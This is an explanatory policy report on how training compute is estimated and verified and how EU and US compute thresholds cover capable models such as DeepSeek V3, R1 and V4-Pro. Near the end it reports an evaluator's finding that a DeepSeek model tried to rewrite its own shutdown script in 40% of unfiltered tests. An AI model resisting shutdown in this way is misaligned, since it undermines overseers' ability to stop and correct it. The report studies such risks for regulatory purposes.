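When a developer publishes the inputs, the error is usually small. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from the hardware formula and the 6PD rule for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

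Utilisation is the hardest input to estimate. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs. If true utilisation is within the wider range, someone who knows the chip-hours exactly and assumes 40% will get an estimate between two-thirds of the true figure and double it. But utilisation can fall outside that range, as it did in DeepSeek-V3's training, which reached only about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak.

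The 6PD rule avoids this guess and gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. A fuller calculation, which accounts for attention and for the roughly 5% of training on very long texts, gives 4.06×10^25, about 7% more.

Developers know more than outsiders, but they can't measure compute exactly either. Current tools cannot separate the utilisation of two jobs that share a chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a hardware component fails about every half hour, which makes chip-by-chip logs unwieldy. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). A provider with estimates of 9×10^24 and 1.26×10^25 FLOP would then have a total of 1.06×10^25, just above the EU threshold. The European Commission did not adopt this rule and lets providers choose a method, so the same provider could report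 9×10^24 if that was its best judgement.

### Disagreements about what to count

Many disputes over what compute to count involve trivial amounts. The research institute AllenAI built Tülu 405B on Llama 3.1 405B and trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Erben and colleagues calculate that this step took 5×10^20 FLOP, about 0.001% of the model's total. They estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B itself took about 1% of the compute used for its pre-training.

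AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained on games against itself, is at the other extreme. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting the search makes the total more than 500 times larger. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, and reasoning models have not reached such a high ratio of search to training compute. By the usual formulas, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so generating the answers took about a quarter of the operations in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. But a developer that used much more search for each training example could get much closer to AlphaGo Zero's ratio.

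Erben and colleagues advised the Commission, yet their proposed count and the European Commission's final one differ in ways that could move a model across the threshold:

| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating reusable synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Leave out | Count |
| Several existing models that a developer combines into one mixture-of-experts model | Count only the largest model's compute | Count all of them |

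If a developer combined eight models trained with 2×10^24 FLOP each, the total before any further training would be 2×10^24 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' proposal and 1.6×10^25 under the Commission's rule. They acknowledge that a developer could use their proposal to hide compute this way, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the 6PD rule could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that uses very short number formats and replaces most multiplications with additions. This would reduce a total of 2×10^25 FLOP to about 5×10^23. But they derived the new factor from BitNet's lower energy use, not from a count of operations, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A provider that relied on the lower factor would be taking a considerable legal risk.

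Published figures may also use a narrower definition of training compute than the law does. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately from its main training-compute figure. The European Commission uses two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" covers only the operations that directly update the parameters, while the broader cumulative count is used to check a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A database or model card could therefore accurately list a model at 9×10^24 FLOP even though its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25.

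### Inferring compute from test scores

Compute estimates have the largest errors when developers disclose none of the figures needed to calculate them, and disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 for openness, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was one of the topics companies were most secretive about. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* adds that developers of several of the most compute-intensive systems no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration.

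For such models Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which works backwards from test scores to compute. Epoch AI describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
2. Drop known models that are less efficient than the Llama 3 family, because the models in question are recent and probably turn compute into ability at least as well as Llama 3 does.
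3. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to training compute.
4. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
5. Take the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

Where possible, Epoch AI then combines the result with other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had. It estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train. For that model, it could also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said training had cost "a few $10M's". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2×10^25 FLOP, so his remark supports placing the model above the EU threshold.

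In its simplest form, the curve in step 3 is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b · log10 C))

Here C is training compute, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the known models. Suppose models trained with 10^24 FLOP score 50% on a hypothetical benchmark and those trained with 10^25 score 73%. A score of 62% then implies 3.1×10^24 FLOP and a score of 64% implies 3.8×10^24, which is about a fifth more. The curve is much flatter near the top. A score of 90% implies 1.6×10^26 FLOP and a score of 92% implies 2.8×10^26, so the same two-point difference raises the estimate by three quarters. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved are therefore of little use for estimating training compute.

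Benchmark imputation also treats every improvement in training methods as extra compute. Epoch AI did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models in its sample, because algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. Epoch also does not use it for reasoning models, since their scores depend partly on how much reasoning they do before answering. Most of the strongest models released since then are reasoning models, so the method is now of little use for the models that regulators most want to place above or below the thresholds.

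### How large the errors were

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated each removed model's compute from its scores. In one test, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Yes |
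| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Yes |

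Epoch AI reports that compute estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, and calls them "fairly speculative". Two of the seven estimates wrongly put models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when their true totals were 6×10^24 to 8×10^24 FLOP.

The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model. The error for DeepSeek-V3 would probably have been larger. V3 beat GPT-4o on four of the five tests compared earlier, and Epoch AI imputed 3.8×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. Had DeepSeek published no training details, the same method would presumably have given V3 a similar figure, more than ten times the true one, and public records would have listed V3 as above the EU threshold. Benchmark imputation is least accurate for capable models trained with little compute, the same models that make the threshold seem to miss capable systems.

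If OpenAI trained GPT-4o as efficiently as DeepSeek trained V3, GPT-4o's own total could even be below 10^25 FLOP.

### The chance of being on the wrong side

Epoch AI does not convert its average error into a probability that a model is on the wrong side of the threshold. The calculation of that probability below is this reference's own. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a log-normal distribution), so that a twofold overestimate is as likely as a twofold underestimate, that the method has no overall bias, and that nothing else is known about the model's training, such as how many chips its developer had.

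An error of a factor of 2.2 is log10(2.2) = 0.342 on the logarithmic scale. In a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is 0.798 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is:

s = 0.342 / 0.798 ≈ 0.43

The chance that a model with an imputed compute of C is really above the EU threshold is then:

P = 1 − Φ((25 − log10 C) / s)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. For a model at 5×10^24 FLOP, log10 C is 24.70, the threshold is 0.70 standard deviations above that, and P is about 24%.

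| Imputed compute (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25, if s = 0.43 | If s = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10^24 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3×10^24 | 11% | 7% |
| 5×10^24 | 24% | about 20% |
| 8×10^24 | 41% | 39% |
| 2×10^25 | 76% | about 80% |

The last column allows for a different reading of Epoch AI's average. Epoch AI seems to have averaged the error factors themselves, because the seven factors in its test have an ordinary mean of 2.2, while averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 2.0. A log-normal distribution with an ordinary mean error factor of 2.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, which also comes close to reproducing the upper limit of 5.0.

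Even the lower percentages may be too high for recent models. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and better training methods since then would raise imputed figures further. However, seven tests are too few to measure a bias, and they are not independent because the largest Llama 3 model appears twice.

These percentages do not apply to models with published training details. V3's total is about 3×10^24 FLOP, but the 11% chance of exceeding the EU threshold does not apply to it because its estimate comes from parameters, tokens and chip-hours rather than test scores.

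Epoch AI also gives every record in its wider database a confidence label. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), "confident" figures are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10 and "speculative" ones to within 30. Epoch AI treats these ranges as 90% intervals. With the same bell curve, a model recorded at 5×10^24 FLOP would have a 15% chance of exceeding 10^25 if labelled "confident", 31% if "likely" and 37% if "speculative". Epoch AI calls its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label implies a range of 7×10^23 to 6×10^26 FLOP, which includes both the EU threshold and the state trigger.

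### How many models are in doubt

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it judged to be above 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold, though it could not confidently rule out that they were above it. Some of the 22 had estimates whose error ranges crossed the threshold. For others Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate, but the model's ranking and the developer's resources led it to suspect that the model might be above the threshold.

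The list of 33 is also uncertain. Epoch AI labelled nine of its entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative, and gave no compute figure for eight of the speculative ones. Twelve entries had estimates of 2.2×10^25 FLOP or less, so an average benchmark-imputation error could put them below the threshold, though Epoch AI based several of these estimates on better evidence. Epoch AI used its judgement to include Inflection-2.5. The model's developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25, the amount the company had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model.

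If all 22 doubtful models were really above the threshold, the covered group would grow from 33 to 55. A more realistic estimate is that about five would be above it, assuming each had been imputed at 5×10^24 FLOP.

These counts are now old. *Data on AI Models*, which Epoch AI last updated in September 2025, still gave the June total of "over 30". Developers announced about two models a month above the threshold during 2024, and at that pace roughly 36 more would have followed by December 2026. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

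Researchers have since found better ways to estimate the size of a closed model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from a model's answers to 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, on the principle that a model needs parameters to store facts. After calibration on 93 open-weight models, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two of the true size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds on size from how well models remember well-known texts.

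Neither method gives training compute. Li found that factual knowledge in mixture-of-experts models follows total parameters more closely than active ones, but the 6PD rule uses active parameters. Even if an outsider establishes that a model has a trillion total parameters, its training compute could be 2.9×10^24 FLOP (32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens) or 2.1×10^25 FLOP (100 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens). These estimates differ by a factor of seven, and the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them.

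### How much of the gap is uncertainty

The answer depends on what a developer has published and how close the model is to the threshold.

| Models | Error needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | What uncertainty changes |
|---|---|---|
| V3, R1, Kimi K2, V4-Flash | A factor of about 3 to 4 | Nothing |
| Qwen3-235B, V4.1-Flash | A factor of 2.1 to 2.3 | Very little |
| Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | A factor of 1.4 to 1.6 | Possibly their status |
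| V4-Pro | 3% | Its status |
| Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 4, Epoch AI's 22 doubtful models | Unknown | Whether anyone can tell their status |

Estimation error probably doesn't explain the gap in coverage for V3, R1 and Kimi K2. The hardware and parameter methods usually differ by no more than a factor of two, and all three models would still be below the threshold if their compute estimates were too low by that much.

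Of the eight models compared with the frontier in the previous section, only Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are close enough to the threshold that an ordinary measurement error could have wrongly placed them below it. None of the eight compute totals depends on benchmark imputation.

V4-Pro's status depends mainly on method and definition, because its 6PD total omits more computation than the 3% margin. More disclosure would help, but DeepSeek and the Commission could agree on every input and still disagree about how to treat the specialist models.

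When a model's training compute is undisclosed, nobody outside the company can say whether there is a gap. The model may be above the threshold and properly reported to the Commission, above it and unreported, or below it and legal, though the public assumes from its scores that it must be covered. Uncertainty matters more at the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since most models near it are closed. Epoch AI estimated Claude Sonnet 4 at 5×10^25 FLOP and called the figure speculative. If that label means the same 30-fold margin as in the database, the model had a 37% chance of being above the state threshold.

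### Checking a declared figure

Better public estimates would narrow these doubts, but only checks on the developer can settle them. Erben and colleagues review several methods.

The easiest check is to compare the provider's hardware estimate with its parameter estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but this test catches only large errors. A provider that had used 1.2×10^25 FLOP and reported 5×10^24 would be off by a factor of 2.4, not much more than the twofold difference possible between honest estimates. A dishonest provider could also falsify the inputs to both estimates so that they agree.

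A regulator could also check a compute estimate against electricity use. By Epoch AI's method, an H100 rated at 700 watts draws about 1.4 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the building's cooling are included. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes 7 million chip-hours, or nearly 10 gigawatt-hours. But if the chips drew the same power at any utilisation, the same amount of electricity could also have powered a run of 5×10^24 FLOP at 20% or 1.5×10^25 at 60%. The regulator could confirm the chip-hours from an electricity bill, but would still have to rely on the provider for the utilisation figure.

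Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they already record how many chips each customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used the chips for other work. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies. Some developers own their data centres or are closely tied to the company that owns them, which makes the evidence less independent. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments' help or the companies' consent.

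Finding undeclared runs is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must, and keeping a register of large clusters. They cite a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. Such a cluster could reach the EU threshold in about three days at 40% utilisation. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, with about a fiftieth of that peak performance. At V3's average utilisation, those chips would have reached 10^25 FLOP in less than six months. A register limited to the largest clusters would miss developers like DeepSeek.

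Erben and colleagues also propose using benchmark scores to identify models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such results could justify asking questions, but they would also cast suspicion on honest developers with good methods. V3 would have been an obvious suspect, even though its published figures are consistent. Whistleblower protection, which EU law already provides to some extent, avoids this problem but depends on an employee knowing the true figure and deciding to disclose it.

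Stronger technical checks are not yet ready. Chips that securely log their own work could expose both false reports and hidden runs, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not yet exist and would need worldwide cooperation. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a site's power use (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), but this method does not show how much compute a particular model received. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that to prove it had never exceeded a threshold, a developer would have to account for every job in its data centres and show that the total matched their capacity.

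Erben and colleagues considered comparing estimates highly feasible because the AI Act obliges providers to document their training compute and lets the regulator request the records. This is less certain for open-weight models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from keeping this documentation if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on usage. Meeting those conditions gives a regulator the parameter count but not the number of training tokens or the chip-hours. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which normally depends on the compute total. A provider that concludes its model is below 10^25 FLOP can therefore stop keeping the records that would allow someone else to check that conclusion.

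## What the laws can do about a capable model below the line

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be placed in the EU's stricter tier. Article 51(1) of the AI Act has two routes into that tier, and the compute presumption applies only to the first. Under the second, called designation, the Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute. This year's amending law kept both routes, as the consolidated text of 27 July in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows.

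### How designation works

Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, the Commission can start the procedure on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions of Article 51, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, require at least a simple majority of the panel to agree. The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel could not have sent an alert in the first ten months of the rules for general-purpose models.

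The Commission has to weigh criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the number of registered users and the training compute itself, according to the law firm commentary Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Recital 111 adds the kinds of input and output a model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Low compute therefore counts against designation without ruling it out. The Commission says in an online FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so Kimi K2.5, trained to direct copies of itself, would be easier to designate than V3.

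The Act does not make clear how capable a model must be for the Commission to designate it. Article 51 refers to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission would struggle to designate V4-Pro by that standard, because CAISI put it eight months behind the frontier. But Recital 111 describes the same power as covering models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". That threshold captures Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 outscored in December 2024. So V3 would probably qualify under the recital's wording but not under the article's. A provider fighting a designation would presumably argue that the article prevails, because recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

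A model's wide reach is another argument for designating it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider a mainstream app like DeepSeek for designation, whatever its training compute. However, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which popularity alone does not give a model. The users of an open-weight model are also hard to count, because people can run their own copies.

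The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after any decision to keep it. The request must contain objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but need not reopen the case. Providers should find new reasons easily, because the leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a model that equalled the leaders when it was designated would be about seven points behind them by the time its provider could first ask for reassessment.

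The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection, so a designation should become public.

For open-weight models, designation is likely to come too late to have much of its intended effect. Without advance notification, the Commission will usually learn what a model below the threshold can do only after release, when compliance may be harder to ensure, according to Recital 112. CAISI published its evaluation of V4-Pro only about five weeks after release, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights. Designation would still apply to DeepSeek's hosted service and probably to later versions of the model. It would also end the open-source exemption from the documentation duty, and the Commission could then ask for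 the token counts and chip-hours that outsiders lack.

The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). So far it seems to be focusing on the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from several campaign groups and researchers who want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their compute.

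### The EU threshold under review

The Commission can also change the threshold for every model. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold, or to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission would make the change by delegated act, which does not go through the ordinary legislative procedure.

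DeepSeek's success prompted discussions about changing the threshold. In 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it. Regnier did not choose between them, but pointed out that the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities. Pinsent Masons noted that raising the threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, made amid criticism from the Trump administration and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

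Nearly two years later, the EU threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission kept in its July 2025 guidelines. That October, the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies on classifying general-purpose models, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Other studies in the collection propose ways to identify high-impact capabilities and to use a model's reach as a criterion. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission describes the threshold as under review on its summary page.

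### American law

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of designation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) had told the governor's working group on frontier models that a fixed threshold will become obsolete. They said the law should name a competent body to update the threshold and include a statement of purpose to keep that body from extending the law to unrelated uses of AI.

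New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 FLOP, so the distillation clause could have covered models at about a third of the EU threshold.

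The clause would still not have covered DeepSeek's distilled models. R1, the model they were distilled from, was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, and fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version would have cost only about $3,500 at the same rates. The act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so it would not have covered a newcomer that distilled a leading American model for $10 million. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that large companies distil from their own flagship models.

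The clause seems not to have survived. Hochul signed the act after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the new definition as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and mentions neither distilled models nor training cost. The law now closely follows California's. From 2028, the state's Department of Financial Services must report on frontier models every year, including any changes to the law it recommends. It can also make rules to implement the law, though such rules do not normally change a statute's definitions.

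The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, would put the 10^26 definition into federal law. Its main duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If Lambert's rough figure of $500 million a year is right, DeepSeek spends enough to be covered, but it would also need a model above 10^26 FLOP.

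Under the draft, a Commerce Department official would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are the main reason to lower a threshold. If a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Anthropic's proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover such a model from the start.

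### What other thresholds would catch

A regulator choosing a threshold needs to know how many models it will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project this from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to multiply by about 4.1 each year. They assume developers use 30% to 40% of it to train the models they release, and that this share is split between large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81).

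Epoch AI's central forecast is 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. The forecast falls to 61 in its cautious scenario, where investment stalls once the largest cluster costs $30 billion, and rises to 528 in its aggressive scenario, where a single cluster costs about $1 trillion. Epoch expects 30 such models at the start of 2027, and growth at a constant percentage rate from there to 235 would mean about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both forecasts use the same database and date from the spring of 2025. Both probably omit many obscure models, and some of the models they include may never be on sale in the EU.

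| Rule | Models covered | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP | Many more than at 10^25 | V3, R1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, and small models such as Gemma 3 27B | Equally good models trained with less compute in later years |
| Keep 10^25 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 | GPT-5, probably Kimi K3 | V3, R1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 |
| Raise it to 10^26 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, over 200 by 2030 | Grok 4 | All of those, Kimi K3 and probably GPT-5 |
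| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year | Grok 4, perhaps GPT-5 | V3, R1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Kimi K3 |
| A capability test | Depends on the level chosen | Any model that reaches the level | Models that nobody tests properly |

Lowering the threshold is the only change to the compute rule that would cover V3 and R1. It would also cover many more models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25, and a threshold of 10^24 would cover some number in between. The Commission would also have to keep lowering the threshold, by about two thirds a year if efficiency keeps tripling annually. Erben and colleagues consider this a last resort. They warn that a lower threshold would cover many old models, and that the law might then need another condition, such as a development date, to exclude them.

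They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP instead, so that a small regulator can concentrate on the frontier. This would return the workload to roughly its level in mid-2025, when Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It would also release Kimi K3 from the EU's stricter duties, even though K3 has completed AISI's simulated network attack once. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

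A threshold that moves with the frontier covers a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning examine one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, close to the ten or twenty that Erben and colleagues want regulators to watch. The largest known run is Grok 4's, at 5×10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5×10^25, a little below Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. But one company's very large run could raise the threshold enough to exempt its competitors' models. Erben and colleagues also fear that leading companies would choose what to disclose, and when, to influence the threshold.

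The regulator could adjust the threshold to follow the general trend in training compute instead of individual runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and suggest raising the threshold regularly to match. If the Commission had adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and raised it at that rate, the threshold would now be close to 10^27 FLOP, above every run that Epoch AI had listed by September 2026.

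### Testing what models can do

Weil and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter and then testing the models above it, because capability tests track risk more closely than compute does. But models below the threshold would never be tested, so the tests could only remove models from a law's scope. To cover a successor to R1, a law would need to make capability an alternative criterion to compute, or set the compute threshold much lower.

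The EU already has a lower threshold, at 10^23 FLOP, and these models are all well above it. The Commission could use Article 51(3) to add benchmarks for particular dangers, so that a high enough score on a hacking benchmark, for example, would put a model in the stricter tier. Running such tests can be cheap, as AISI's simulated attacks were, but the Commission has few of the skilled staff needed to design them and interpret the results.

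Scores are also not reliable enough for a legal threshold. If the limit for repairing software had been 77, DeepSeek's own score for V4-Pro and CAISI's would have fallen on opposite sides of it. Developers now have good reason to make their models look capable, but if a high score brought legal duties, some would have a reason to make their models look weak, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests.

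On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy based on capability. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, with separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level in any one of these areas | Condition for releasing the weights |
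|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| At least as strong as the best open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, mitigation, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least as strong as the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin |

ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, had recently found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% of tests with them. The tests without filters show what a downloaded copy could do. Assessing each danger separately also improves on a compute threshold.

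But DeepSeek's policy is voluntary. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models. The lowest level also rises over time, because whenever another company releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek can release more capable models of its own under standard procedures.

### The case for accepting the gap

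One argument against lowering the thresholds is that it would burden small developers. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^24 about $1.4 million. A company that can pay $14 million can probably afford a safety team, but a university group or start-up might be able to pay $1.4 million and still have nobody to do the paperwork. Erben and colleagues warn that broad coverage could hold back research institutions and smaller companies in particular.

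But OpenAI and Alibaba, which trained two of the strongest models below the threshold, are large companies. Weil and colleagues suggest explicitly exempting small businesses, or giving them lighter duties, so that lawmakers don't need a high compute threshold to protect them. This answers most of the objection that a lower threshold would burden small developers, though a revenue limit like California's $500 million could also exempt a well-funded developer that gives its models away.

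Legal certainty is a better argument for compute, because a company knows how much compute it will use before a training run but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Runs take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, and a rule that changed partway through would be hard to plan for. Compute can be uncertain too, as V4-Pro shows, but mainly close to the threshold.

Covered models also give regulators some advance warning, and Erben and colleagues add that the threshold does not have to be perfect because the Commission can designate models it misses. This argument is persuasive for V3, since better models were already on sale when DeepSeek released it. It is less persuasive for GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind at hacking. A warning that short helps only if the Commission can act within that time, which it has not yet shown it can do.

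The Commission could make designation quicker and more predictable by announcing in advance which test results would lead to it. A developer could then run the tests after training, before publishing the weights, and learn whether the model would be designated while there was still time to fix it or hold it back.
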